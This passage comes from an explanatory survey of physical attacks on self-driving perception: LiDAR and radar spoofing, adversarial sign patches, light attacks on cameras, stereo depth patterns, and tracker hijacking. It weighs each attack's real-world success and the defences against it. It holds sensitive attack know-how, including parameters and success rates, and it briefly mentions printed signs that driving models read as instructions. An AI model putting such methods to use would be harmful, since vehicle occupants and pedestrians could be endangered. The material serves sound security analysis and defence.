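They then simulated the removal on 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles in KITTI scans, at distances of 6 to 28 metres. The average confidence of Apollo 5.0's detector fell below its threshold once the gap covered 3 degrees for pedestrians and 15 degrees for vehicles. PointPillars failed at 2 degrees for pedestrians and 6 degrees for vehicles. Autoware groups neighbouring points without a confidence score, so the team counted an attack as successful only when every point in the group was gone. This took 8 degrees for pedestrians and 23 degrees for vehicles.

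The physical tests were more modest. A pedestrian crossing 4 metres in front of a stationary vehicle's LiDAR disappeared from Autoware's output while inside the attacked region. The laser worked outdoors at up to 10 metres, but less well at longer distances and in daylight. In a moving test, the team drove a car at about 5 km/h towards a traffic cone 5 metres away. The attack's success rate was 92.7 per cent for removing at least 90 per cent of the cone's points, and 83.6 per cent for removing all of them.

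The collisions happened only in simulation, where Apollo 5.0 drove a car at up to 32 km/h towards a pedestrian or a stationary car on a crossing. The simulation assumed that the attack removed every point in its region. With the obstacle hidden, Apollo accelerated instead of braking. If the obstacle reappeared closer than the braking distance, v²/2a, the car could not stop in time. Some collisions occurred even though the obstacle was in the attacked region for only 40 per cent of the drive.

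Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues report that CARLO did not stop the attack, and they propose two detectors. One checks the scan for false shadows. It detected 91.2 per cent of the attacks but also raised an alarm on 17.5 per cent of the clean data. The other uses horizontal angles. It detected every attack and passed 99.98 per cent of the clean data. If that last figure applies to single scans, the detector would still raise a false alarm about every eight minutes on a sensor that makes ten scans a second, so a stack would need several alarms in a row before acting.

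### Newer sensors

Nearly all these laser attacks assume that the attacker can predict when the sensor will fire. Cao, Zhou and colleagues suggested in 2019 that manufacturers could prevent this by varying the timing or shape of the pulses, and some newer sensors do so, partly to avoid interference from other LiDARs. Timing randomisation makes a false pulse arrive at an unpredictable moment relative to the sensor's own, so the false points scatter over random distances. A sensor that uses pulse fingerprinting gives its pulses a recognisable pattern and rejects echoes that lack it.

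To test how much these features help, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues measured attacks on nine LiDAR models, old and new, and modelled the effects on three types of detector trained on five datasets. They could place points in a chosen pattern only on the VLP-16, an ageing sensor. Much of the earlier work on false cars had assumed that attackers could do this.

IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds* reported that newer sensors hindered attacks that create false objects, but that hiding objects worked on both generations. The filter-based removal attack failed on the newer sensors because it needs synchronisation, so the team developed one that does not. Their laser fires pulses so rapidly that some arrive nearly every time the sensor waits for an echo, which replaces the real points with random ones. The attack removed more than 5,000 points from an area of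 10 by 10 metres, enough to cover five cars.

It was still unclear whether anyone could spoof the LiDAR of a car moving at normal speed. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a system that finds the LiDAR on an approaching vehicle, tracks it and keeps the laser aimed at it (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, 2025). They also adapted the rapid-pulse attack to sensors with pulse fingerprinting, using partial knowledge of the sensor's scan timing. They attacked from as far as 110 metres. The system hid an object from a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h with at least 96 per cent success until the vehicle was 20 metres away.

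At 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, a car that first detects an obstacle at 20 metres has to brake at

a = v² / 2d = 16.7² / (2 × 20) ≈ 7 m/s²

and it has to start at once. At the gentler 3 m/s² assumed earlier for the stop sign, it would need 46 metres. An object that stays hidden until 20 metres would thus leave the vehicle with an emergency stop at best, unless another sensor detects the object.

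The team also tested the removal attack on a vehicle running Autoware, but under much gentler conditions. According to their project page, the vehicle moved at 5 km/h, at night, on a private road, and carried a VLP-32c, an older-generation sensor. The 60 km/h result therefore shows that an attacker can corrupt the sensor's data at speed, but not that Autoware would have hit something at 60 km/h.

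In *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a team at Zhejiang University attacked LiDARs with electromagnetic interference instead of light. Radio-frequency signals can enter a LiDAR's receiving circuit, internal monitoring sensors and beam-steering parts, even though manufacturers test for electromagnetic compatibility. In experiments with five commercial LiDARs, the team added and removed points, disturbed their positions and switched sensors off. Pulse fingerprinting checks the light that reaches the receiver, so it gives no obvious protection against signals that enter through the electronics.

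*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) proposes a way to undo the rapid-pulse attack. It argues that reconstruction cannot start from the finished point cloud, because after the attack the cloud is almost pure noise and false points statistically resemble real ones. A stack might detect the noise, but it still could not determine what was on the road. The method therefore uses the full waveform, the light signal that the receiver records over time before the sensor reduces it to single distances. *ATLAS* (2026) provides a benchmark for evaluating detectors. It simulates false and missing points over a sequence of scans, whereas many earlier tests treated each scan separately.

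Two papers from 2026 describe new ways around the sensor's protection. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* concerns malware inside the LiDAR that a modulated signal can activate from a distance. *MirrorDrift* used a moving mirror to cause errors in position matching on a sensor with built-in interference protection. Like a shaped object, the mirror reflects the sensor's own light, so the protection has no foreign pulse to reject.

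### Radar

Automotive radar also measures distance from delay, but it uses a continuous radio wave instead of short pulses. It sends out a chirp, a signal whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the transmitter has moved on to a higher frequency, and the difference f between the two reveals the distance:

f = S · 2d / c

where S is the rate at which the frequency rises. Suppose it rises by 20 megahertz per microsecond. An echo from a car 50 metres away takes a third of a microsecond, so the difference is about 6.7 megahertz. The radar obtains the car's speed from small shifts in the echo's phase between chirps, and its direction from phase differences between several antennas.

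An attacker who transmits a matching chirp slightly earlier or later changes this difference and therefore the distance the radar computes. A false phase shift produces a false speed. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* lists four possible effects: false objects, hidden objects, objects in the wrong place and objects in the wrong direction. These attacks can also affect ordinary cars, which use radar for automatic emergency braking, blind-spot detection and lane-change assistance.

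To hide an object, the attacker has to overwhelm the radar's receiver with a strong signal, even though false signals weaken with distance. Faking an object's direction requires precise control of angles, and making a real object appear to move requires sending false signals continuously. The attacker also has to match the victim radar's chirps, whose details are not public for closed commercial radars. *MadRadar* (2023) addresses this problem by treating the radar as a black box. In 2021, a different Sun and colleagues had already studied both attacks on vehicle radar and defences against them.

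Other attacks don't need to generate a matching chirp because they reflect the radar's own. *TileMask* (2023) uses passive reflection to attack radar object detection, and *MetaWave* (2023) uses tags enhanced with metamaterials, whose fine structure changes how they reflect radio waves. According to *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, such passive tags can create false objects as well as hide real ones. *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (2026) applies the same idea using engineered surfaces. A radar that authenticates its chirps would accept a plain reflection from such a tag because the signal is its own.

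## Camera attacks and how they fare on cars on sale

LiDAR and radar emit their own signals, but a camera only records the light that enters its lens. The driving software treats the image as accurate, and treats anything the detector identifies as a stop sign or a pedestrian as real. Attacks on commercial driving cameras go back to at least 2015, when *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* covered Mobileye's C2-270. Most of the later evidence comes from public detection models, and a patch that fools one of these models may have no effect on a production car.

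### Printed patches and projected pictures

A detector learns from labelled images which combinations of edges, colours and textures indicate a stop sign. These need not be the features people use, such as the red octagon and the four letters. A printed patch exploits this difference by adding features that lower the detector's confidence in the sign, while a person just sees a stop sign with a sticker on it. A pattern on the back of a vehicle can work in the same way.

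Hiding attacks make the detector miss a real sign, while appearing attacks, usually using a poster, make it report a sign that isn't there. Fine detail blurs at a distance, so SIB, one of the stop-sign attacks described earlier, puts a small pattern that works from close up inside a larger one that works from far away.

If a car's software is closed, the attacker designs the patch on a public model, known as a surrogate, and the patch works only if it also fools the car's own model. Such transfer is plausible because models trained on similar images often learn similar features. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists the transfer rates that the designers of three hiding attacks had reported: 18.9 per cent for RP2, 46.1 per cent for SIB and 89.8 per cent for FTE.

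An attacker who uses a projector or a screen doesn't need to print anything and can remove the image after a moment. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues used split-second images against driver-assistance systems from Mobileye and Tesla. A projected pedestrian has no body, but it has the outline and colours of a person, so a detector that judges by appearance alone can't tell it from a real one. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the detector, because the image contains the same features as a photograph of a real pedestrian.

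### Looking for a traffic light in the wrong place

Tang and colleagues (2021) attacked Apollo's traffic-light detection through the vehicle's position, which determines where in the camera image the software looks for a light. If the position is wrong, the software searches the wrong part of the image, even when the image itself is sound.

A rough calculation shows how sensitive this step can be. A sideways position error e shifts the expected place of a light at distance D by

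shift = f · e / D

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, an error of one metre shifts the expected place of a light 40 metres away by 50 pixels. A housing 30 centimetres wide covers only 15 pixels at that distance. Whether the light is still inside the search area then depends on how wide a margin the software leaves. If it is outside, the detector may find no light at all, or it may find the light for a neighbouring lane and report that one's colour. An error in the vehicle's heading has a similar effect, and it does not shrink with distance.

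Protection has to come from localisation or a search area wide enough to allow for position errors. A better traffic-light detector would not help, since the light may be missing from the part of the image the detector receives.

### Light aimed at the image sensor

Kühr and colleagues (2024) point out that a camera corrects defective pixels, reduces noise and adjusts brightness before any detector receives the image. They found little security research on these processing steps. Two attacks exploit the way a camera collects light over time.

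Most car cameras expose an image row by row, with each row starting slightly later than the one above. If a lamp changes colour or brightness during this process, it affects some rows more than others and leaves horizontal stripes in the image. The extra light in row v is

g(v) = (1/T) ∫ f(t) dt, from t = vr to t = vr + T

where f(t) is the lamp's brightness at time t, r is the delay between rows and T is the exposure time. Because g is an average over the exposure, a long exposure smooths out rapid flicker and weakens the stripes. A person looking at the lamp sees steady light, because the flicker is too fast for the eye.

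*Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes GhostStripe, a system that uses this effect. An LED near a traffic sign projects stripes that make the car's software read the sign as a different one. The stripes drift through the image unless the LED is synchronised with the camera, and the sign moves and grows in the image as the car approaches. GhostStripe therefore tracks the vehicle and adjusts the LED continuously.

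The basic version produced a stable wrong reading in up to 94 per cent of frames, but the attacker could not choose which wrong sign the software reported. A second version let the attacker choose the sign and succeeded in up to 97 per cent of cases. It requires a sensor clipped to the power wire of the victim's camera, so the attacker must get to the car beforehand, for example through a dishonest garage. Both versions also assume that the attacker knows the camera's specifications and can at least run the car's sign classifier. Guo and colleagues tested the attack on an outdoor testbed and in the laboratory, using a camera from Baidu's reference design for Apollo. These component-level results, for a classifier the team could query, do not establish that a production car would misread the sign.

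The other attack targets high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, which helps a camera capture scenes with both deep shadow and bright light. Many HDR cameras take several exposures in quick succession. One commercial sensor uses exposures of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. Software then merges the exposures as if the lighting had stayed the same throughout. A short pulse of light can fall within the long exposure and miss the others, so the software combines images taken under different lighting.

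Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, tested pulsed light on seven stand-alone cameras and on the comma 3X, a device that runs openpilot. The added light sometimes made the image darker. On a Wyze security camera, steady light raised the median brightness from 11.2 to 68.2 and randomly timed flashes raised it to 81.5, but the attack lowered it to 9.0. The merging software may have discarded the overexposed image that held most of the detail in dark areas, but the team could not check because the manufacturers keep their software secret. Under attack, half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro were at least 80 per cent darker than under steady light. Other cameras produced brighter images or lost contrast in only part of the frame.

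Pulsed light also darkened frames from a camera running without HDR, so HDR is not the only cause. Of that camera's frames, 27.0 per cent were at least 50 per cent darker than under steady light, but only 1.0 per cent were at least 80 per cent darker. The most extreme darkening occurred on cameras that use HDR or something similar.

The attack also depends heavily on darkness and short range. In a simulation with the lamp 4 metres away, the strongest source darkened the image by 80.2 per cent at night but changed it by only 3.5 per cent in daylight. The effect fell sharply beyond about 10 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 0.7 seconds, so a roadside lamp would have very little time to affect a passing car.

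The openpilot test took place outdoors with the car parked and the lamp 3 metres away. The lamp severely darkened the area around a traffic cone in 23.0 per cent of frames and reduced the contrast between target and background by up to 90.8 per cent. The screen showed neither openpilot's usual green path nor the red one that marks a blocked road. Domeke and colleagues did not observe the software's internal state, so it is unclear from the missing path how a moving car would have behaved.

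They also built a defence that rejects any exposure that is inconsistent with the others. It rejected all 756 corrupted exposures and no clean ones in a night-time test, and reduced the median brightness error from 60.46 to 12.60 per cent. The test used the team's own merging software because camera makers do not give outsiders access to theirs.

### Repeating patterns and stereo depth

A stereo camera has two lenses a fixed distance B apart. A nearby object appears at different horizontal positions in the two images, and the difference d, called the disparity, gives the distance:

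Z = f · B / d

To find d, the software compares a small piece of the left image with positions along the same row of the right image. It chooses the position with the lowest matching cost C, a measure of how much the two pieces differ. This works as long as only one position matches well. On a pattern that repeats every s pixels, many positions match almost equally well, as *DepthVanish* (2025) sets out:

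C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns) for every whole number n

Suppose the focal length is 700 pixels and the lenses are 12 centimetres apart, so that the distance in metres is Z = 84/d, where d is the disparity in pixels. An object 12 metres away has a disparity of 7 pixels. If its surface carries a pattern that repeats every 3 pixels, disparities of 4 and 10 pixels match too, and the software may report a distance of 21 metres, which is 9 metres too far, or 8.4 metres, which is 3.6 metres too close.

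Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, found that attackers can finely control this error with simple repeating patterns. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras are calibrated and how they sample the scene into pixels. They tested two standard matching algorithms, three learned depth models, a model that combines stereo with LiDAR, and two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. On the ZED2, the attack made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or up to 12 metres closer.

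A vehicle could brake too late if an obstacle seems farther away than it is, or needlessly if the obstacle seems closer. University of Florida researchers demonstrated needless braking with a real vehicle by projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, which made the stereo system place part of the car too close (*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, 2026). Half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. The tests at driving speed, up to 40 km/h, ran in the simulator CARLA.

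Regular patterns also occur without an attacker, for example on fences, and the project's leader, Sara Rampazzi, calls this a safety problem as well. But repetition alone does not always mislead a stereo camera. In a test reported in *DepthVanish*, a simple repeated patch 7 metres away produced an estimate of 7.1 metres. The attack on the ZED2 was tuned to the way such cameras sample and match an image, which may explain why it worked where the plain patch did not.

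Strong lights can cause similar matching errors. A bright lamp can produce a round spot of lens flare in each of the two images, and *DoubleStar* (2021) showed that depth software may mistake the two spots for one nearby obstacle.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues report that existing defences failed against their patterns. Their own defence uses similarity scores to detect when several matches are about equally good, and suppresses the doubtful depth values.

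### Thirty tests on four cars

Wang and colleagues ran what they describe as the first large-scale test of physical attacks on commercial traffic-sign recognition. They borrowed or rented four cars from a list of five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they do not reveal which four they tested or which results belong to which car.

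The team reproduced three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, and designed each on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. This gave six patches for stop signs and six for 25 mph speed-limit signs. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, so there were 30 combinations of car and patch. The team tested each combination three times, driving past the sign at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons.

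An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Drivers need a stop sign displayed before they pass it, but the cars display a new speed limit only after passing the sign, when the limit begins to apply. Every car displayed the right sign every time when the signs were untouched.

| Car and function | Attacks that succeeded | Remembers a sign after it disappears |
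|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Only two combinations (6.7 per cent) succeeded, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. The two were RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN and SIB designed on YOLOv5, which both worked against C2's stop-sign function in all three runs. FTE failed on every car, although it had the highest transfer rate on public models and its designers had reported success against an unnamed commercial vehicle.

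Results on public models therefore greatly overstated the average success of attacks on cars, but they also did not predict that RP2, with a transfer rate below 20 per cent, would work every time on one function of one car. Wang and colleagues suggest that C2's maker may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, or that the system may use an older model because development cycles are long, but they could not verify either explanation from outside.

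Three runs are also too few to rule out occasional success. A patch that worked half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight. The failures are more convincing taken together, because 28 different combinations failed in all 84 of their runs.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is too high because they count every sale by all five brands, including the brand they did not test, and assume that a single model represents everything its maker sells.

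### Cars that remember where a sign was

One likely reason for the failures is that some cars store the signs they detect. The team showed each stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the spot. In every run, C2, C3 and C4 behaved as though the sign were still there. They had stored its type and location and kept both until they passed the spot. An ordinary object tracker would have dropped the sign within about three seconds.

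Hiding a sign is much harder when the car stores it after a single brief detection on the approach. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to register a false sign, because a poster only has to fool the detector once. One second of display was long enough for three of the cars, so a projected sign might stay in memory long after the projector is off.

But memory cannot explain all the results. All six attacks on C1 failed even though it did not keep signs in memory, while two attacks succeeded on C2, which did keep stop signs in memory. The patches probably failed on C1 because its detector had learned different features from those the surrogate models had learned. The two patches that succeeded on C2 must have kept working for the car's entire approach to the sign.

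Maps cannot explain the failures either. The team had temporarily put the signs on a roof, so no map would have included them, and the manufacturers' manuals mention only cameras as the source for sign recognition.

### Revised success rates

Researchers usually report the average share of frames in which an attack works. That average doesn't show whether the attack succeeds against a car that remembers the signs it has detected. Suppose a patch meant to hide a sign fails in every frame of the first half of the car's approach and works in every frame of the second. The average is 50 per cent, but the car detects the sign in the first half and remembers it, so the attack always fails. An attack that creates a false sign and works in the same frames has the same average but always succeeds, because the car remembers the false sign once it detects it.

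Wang and colleagues therefore divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If the attack works in stretch j with probability p_j, the revised rates are

hiding: p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m

appearing: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_m)

The number of stretches is m = d/(vt), where d is the distance at which the detector first recognises an untouched sign, v is the speed and t is the time the car needs to memorise the sign. With five stretches and a 50 per cent chance of success in each, a hiding attack succeeds 3.1 per cent of the time and an appearing attack 96.9 per cent.

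The team then remeasured the three hiding attacks on public models, using printed signs outdoors. The table compares the usual average with the revised rate for the model each attack was designed on and for six other models.

| Attack | On its own model: average → revised | On six other models: average → revised |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% → 6.6% | 42.6% → 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% → 45.1% | 38.9% → 12.4% |
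| FTE | 47.5% → 5.2% | 35.7% → 11.0% |

A hiding attack can fail if it is weak over just one range of distances. On its own model, FTE worked in 88.9 per cent of frames within 5 metres but in only 3.1 per cent between 15 and 20 metres, where the detector would almost certainly have recognised the sign.

The revision raises the success rates of appearing attacks, whereas it lowers those of hiding attacks. SIB's false stop sign had a revised rate of 87.6 per cent on its own model and 64.2 per cent on the others, far above the rates for SIB's hiding attack. The nested pattern described earlier matters less by the revised measure. Adding it to RP2's false sign raised the average rate by 22 percentage points but the revised rate only from 98.2 to 100 per cent, because the sign without it already fooled the detector at least once on nearly every approach.

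The formula, like the 71-frame stop-sign calculation, assumes that success in each stretch is independent of success in the others, so it may understate how often a consistent patch hides the sign.

The formula also suggests that the tests on real cars may have been unusually hard for the attacker. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than 4 at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to memorise a sign and the patch has a 90 per cent chance of working in each second, then by the formula the patch would hide the sign on about 10 per cent of approaches at 5 mph and about 67 per cent at 30 mph. Some of the patches that failed in the car park might therefore succeed on a road. This is more likely for C2, C3 and C4 than for C1, because memory was not the obstacle on C1.

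The study did not test false signs, the attack the formula favours most, on the four cars. Wang and colleagues list only one earlier test of a false sign on a commercial car of known make. Sato, Yue and colleagues tested a Tesla in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models* (2024).

### Emergency lights

Public models can also mislead researchers who use them to explain failures of commercial cars. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams et al., 2025) began with 16 documented crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. Driver distraction was a primary cause, but the technical causes remained unexplained. The team wondered whether the flashing lights had affected the detector.

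Researchers filmed a car with emergency lights through the cameras of seven driver-assistance products, including a 2023 Tesla Model 3, and ran four public object detectors on the recordings. On the Tesla footage, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with them on, dipping below 0.4 for three of the detectors. In one pair of Tesla frames, the score from the detector SSD dropped from 0.98 to 0.03.

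There is good evidence that the lights caused this. In recordings from another camera, all four detectors' confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, and a light sensor pointed at the same lamp measured the same frequency. The flare changes the colours of the car in the image. The effect was much stronger in darkness, where one detector's confidence fell as low as 0.59, compared with 0.95 in bright daylight. It also varied with the type of lamp. With a blue lamp, the detector Faster R-CNN recognised the car with a confidence of 0.9 in 90 per cent of frames, but with a red and blue lamp its confidence was below 0.4 in 20 per cent of frames.

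Three object trackers did not make up for the missed detections. At 1.3 flashes a second, a detector that fails for half of each cycle loses the car for about 0.4 seconds at a time, or nine frames on the test's 24-frame-per-second camera. Autoware and Apollo delete a track after only five or six misses.

Feldman and colleagues show that emergency lights at night can defeat common detectors, which gives investigators something specific to check. They acknowledge that the real cause of the 16 crashes may be different. They had the image from Tesla's camera but not Tesla's detection software, so they could not establish whether it fails in the same way.

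The team also built a defence that runs the original detector alongside a second one, which was retrained on images with emergency lights and receives each frame with the flare removed. On YouTube videos of emergency vehicles, the defence raised the average confidence of two of the detectors by 0.20 and their lowest confidence values by 0.33.

These experiments come close to a real drive in very different degrees:

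| Experiment | Equipment | Conditions | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Four cars on sale | Moving at 5 mph | Sign on the car's display |
| Bhupathiraju and colleagues | Test vehicle with stereo vision | Closed site, and up to 40 km/h in simulation | Estimated distance, emergency braking |
| Guo and colleagues | Camera from Apollo's reference design | Outdoor and laboratory testbeds | Type of sign recognised |
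| Domeke and colleagues | comma 3X running openpilot | Parked car | Camera image, path on the screen |
| Feldman and colleagues | Seven driver-assistance cameras | Recorded video | Confidence of public detectors |

The successful attacks on C2 removed a sign from the driver's display. A driver watching the road would still have seen the sign, and the team did not test whether any car would have driven through a junction by itself.

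### What manufacturers and regulators answered

Wang and colleagues told all four manufacturers about their results. Feldman and colleagues wrote to the makers of the seven products and to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The regulator replied that it knew of driver-assistance systems that, in certain circumstances, "have not responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present". Tesla thanked the team but said that adversarial changes to the environment were "outside the scope of our bug bounty program", which pays people who report security flaws.

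Mobileye gave a fuller answer in The Drive's *Research shows how self driving AI can be hijacked* (2026), an article prompted by research on printed signs that some driving models read as instructions. The company described a majority vote in which, if camera and radar disagree, the system follows whichever one matches the LiDAR. Its cars also share data about the road, so the system gives less weight to a new sign that other vehicles have ignored.

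The vote could expose a projected pedestrian, because radar and LiDAR would detect nothing there. It helps less with a false stop sign, because radar cannot read signs, and it cannot help a car that has only a camera. Feldman and colleagues give Mobileye's own 630 PRO as an example of such a system. Shared road data protects better against false signs, if enough equipped cars have already passed the spot.

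## Object tracking

A planner works from tracks, so a detection affects the driving only after the tracker accepts it. Tracking relies on detector errors being short and scattered, in which case a record built over many frames is more reliable than any single frame. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary errors, but an attacker can choose when and where errors occur.

### From detections to tracks

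Most driving stacks build tracks from a detector's output, an approach called tracking by detection. *Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2020) studies the version that Apollo and Autoware use, which links objects by the position of their boxes.

When a new image arrives, the tracker first predicts where each box should be. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, which stores a position x and a velocity v for every track. With time counted in frames, the predicted position is

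x′ = x + v

The tracker then compares the predicted boxes with the detected ones, usually by intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. A matching algorithm finds the best overall pairing of tracks and detections, and the tracker rejects any pair that overlaps too little.

For each accepted pair, the filter corrects its estimate using the detected position z:

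new x = x′ + a(z − x′)

new v = v + b(z − x′)

The gains a and b depend on the detector noise assumed in the filter. The higher the gains, the more closely the track follows each new box rather than its own prediction.

The tracker creates a track only after the detector has found an object in H frames, and deletes it only after R frames without a match. Jia and colleagues took their main settings from earlier research, which recommended 0.2 seconds of frames for H and two seconds for R, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second. With these settings, a false box that appears for a tenth of a second never becomes a track. If the detector loses a real car for a second, the tracker keeps the car's track and the filter moves it along at the last known velocity. An attacker has to hide the car for two seconds without a break to get its track deleted.

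### Why 98 per cent may not be enough

Jia and colleagues concluded that an attack on detection alone needs a success rate above 98 per cent to affect tracking. For example, if a patch repeatedly hides a car for 59 frames and the detector finds it in the 60th, the track never disappears, even though the patch has worked in 98.3 per cent of frames. The best road test they knew of had reached a success rate of about 70 per cent.

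The 98 per cent figure depends on the deletion setting, although later papers often repeat it as if it applied to every tracker. The same reasoning gives 83 per cent for Apollo's limit of six misses and 80 per cent for Autoware's limit of five. This reasoning also assumes that the rare detections come at the worst moments for the attacker. If a patch hides the car in each frame with an independent probability of 0.98, a given run of 60 frames has about a 30 per cent chance of containing no detection (0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30). An attacker who prevents a track from starting does not have to delete one. Wang and colleagues' redesigned stop-sign patches worked with average miss rates below 90 per cent.

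### A false velocity

Jia and colleagues found that moving a track takes far less effort than deleting it. Their patch has two effects on the detector in the same frame. It removes the car's true box and adds a box of similar size slightly to one side. The false box still overlaps the predicted one, so the tracker matches it to the existing track, and the filter computes a sideways velocity from the shift. The attacker wants the largest shift δ that the tracker will still accept:

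maximise C(z + δ, track) subject to C ≤ λ

Here C is the matching cost, which rises as the overlap shrinks, and λ is the highest cost the tracker allows. The team calls this attack tracker hijacking.

A simplified example shows how the error outlasts the attack. A car drives ahead of the victim at the same speed, so its box stays in the same place in the image. The box is 200 pixels wide, the gains are a = 0.75 and b = 0.5, and the tracker requires an overlap of at least 0.3. Positions are measured in pixels to the right of the car's true position.

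| Frame | Detected position | Predicted position | Overlap | Track position after update | Track velocity per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (attack) | 60 | 0 | 0.54 | 45 | 30 |
| 2 (attack) | 135 | 75 | 0.54 | 120 | 60 |
| 3 | 0 | 180 | 0.05 | 180 | 60 |
| 4 | 0 | 240 | 0 | 240 | 60 |

In frame 3 the attack is over and the detector again reports the car's true position. But the tracker predicts a position 180 pixels to the right, so the two boxes overlap too little to be matched and the track continues uncorrected on its false course. If the attack had stopped after frame 1, the true box would have overlapped the prediction by 0.45 and the track would have recovered.

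The tracker now treats the real car as a new object and gives it a track only after six detections, in frame 8. By then the old track is 480 pixels to the right. If the car is 1.8 metres wide, that is about 4.3 metres, more than the width of a lane. The stack keeps the old track until it has gone 60 frames without a match, and the prediction module can extend the track's false motion into a forecast.

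Jia and colleagues describe two attacks. In a move-out attack, as in the example, the car ahead seems to leave the lane and the victim may hit it. In a move-in attack, a parked car seems to pull out and the victim brakes unnecessarily. With the recommended settings, the false car in a move-in attack can persist for two seconds after the patch stops working. In a move-out attack, the tracker loses the car ahead for only about 0.2 seconds, in which a vehicle at 72 km/h covers 4 metres. A move-out attack would therefore cause a crash only if the vehicles were already very close or the attacker kept the car hidden for longer.

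The team tested the attack only on edited video, using 20 clips from a public driving dataset and the YOLOv3 detector. They counted the attack as successful if the tracker could no longer match the real car to its old track. This took two to three consecutive frames on average. A single frame was enough in 50 or 30 per cent of cases, depending on the filter's noise setting, and three frames were enough almost every time. A patch that only hid the car succeeded in at most about 25 per cent of cases until it had hidden the car for R frames.

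The near-perfect rate appears to overstate what a patch can do. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2020 evaluation specified the false boxes by hand instead of obtaining them from the detector. In its own tests of patches generated by the published method, about 21 per cent succeeded on digital video and none in the physical world. The two papers share an author, Chen, so this is partly a research group correcting its own earlier result. The tracker is still flawed, because the filter responds as described to any false box it receives, but the 2020 work lacked a reliable way to produce one.

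### Projected patterns and single-object trackers

*Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2022) describes the first physical hijack, which targeted Siamese trackers. These find an object by comparing its appearance in earlier frames with the new image. A neural network produces a heat map marking each region as target or background, and the tracker places its box where the map indicates the target. Siamese trackers need no velocity estimate, so the method of Jia and colleagues, which relies on one, does not work on them.

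The AttrackZone attack projects a faint noise pattern onto the surroundings to shift the heat map towards a place the attacker has chosen. A projector cannot change the sky or a pane of glass, so the attack first uses a 3D scan of the scene to find surfaces that will show the pattern. It also runs each pattern through a Kalman filter and discards those that the filter would correct. If a large shift would look too fast, the attacker can split it into smaller ones.

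AttrackZone moved the box as intended in 95.5 per cent of cases on the trackers' own test videos and in 91.1 per cent on simulated scenes. In tests with a real projector, camera and vehicles, the rate was 80.8 to 89 per cent, depending on whether the team computed the patterns live or in advance. The attack took 0.3 to 3 seconds on average. It needed 63 to 82 per cent of the surroundings to be usable for projection, which is a difficult condition to meet on an open road.

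Muller and colleagues name collisions as a consequence of AttrackZone, but they measured where the tracker's bounding box moved. Their simulated scenes were recorded in advance, so no vehicle could react. It is also doubtful that the result applies to self-driving systems. Ma and colleagues object that self-driving vehicles have to follow many objects at once, while AttrackZone attacks trackers built to follow one. Such trackers are common in security cameras.

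### A screen on the back of a car

ControlLoc targets the same trackers that Jia and colleagues attacked. A screen on the back of a vehicle shows the patch for a few frames of what otherwise looks like an advertisement. A printed patch would not work, because the attack has to move the bounding box first and then hide the car.

Producing the false box is hard because the patch must simultaneously make the detector drop the true box, report a false one with high confidence, and give it the right position and shape. The 2020 method added these aims together with fixed weights, and progress on one undid progress on another. With some weights both boxes vanished, and with others the true box stayed. Ma and colleagues' software first adjusts the confidence scores until the false box is the only one around the car, then corrects its position and shape. If the true box returns, the software goes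 back to adjusting the scores.

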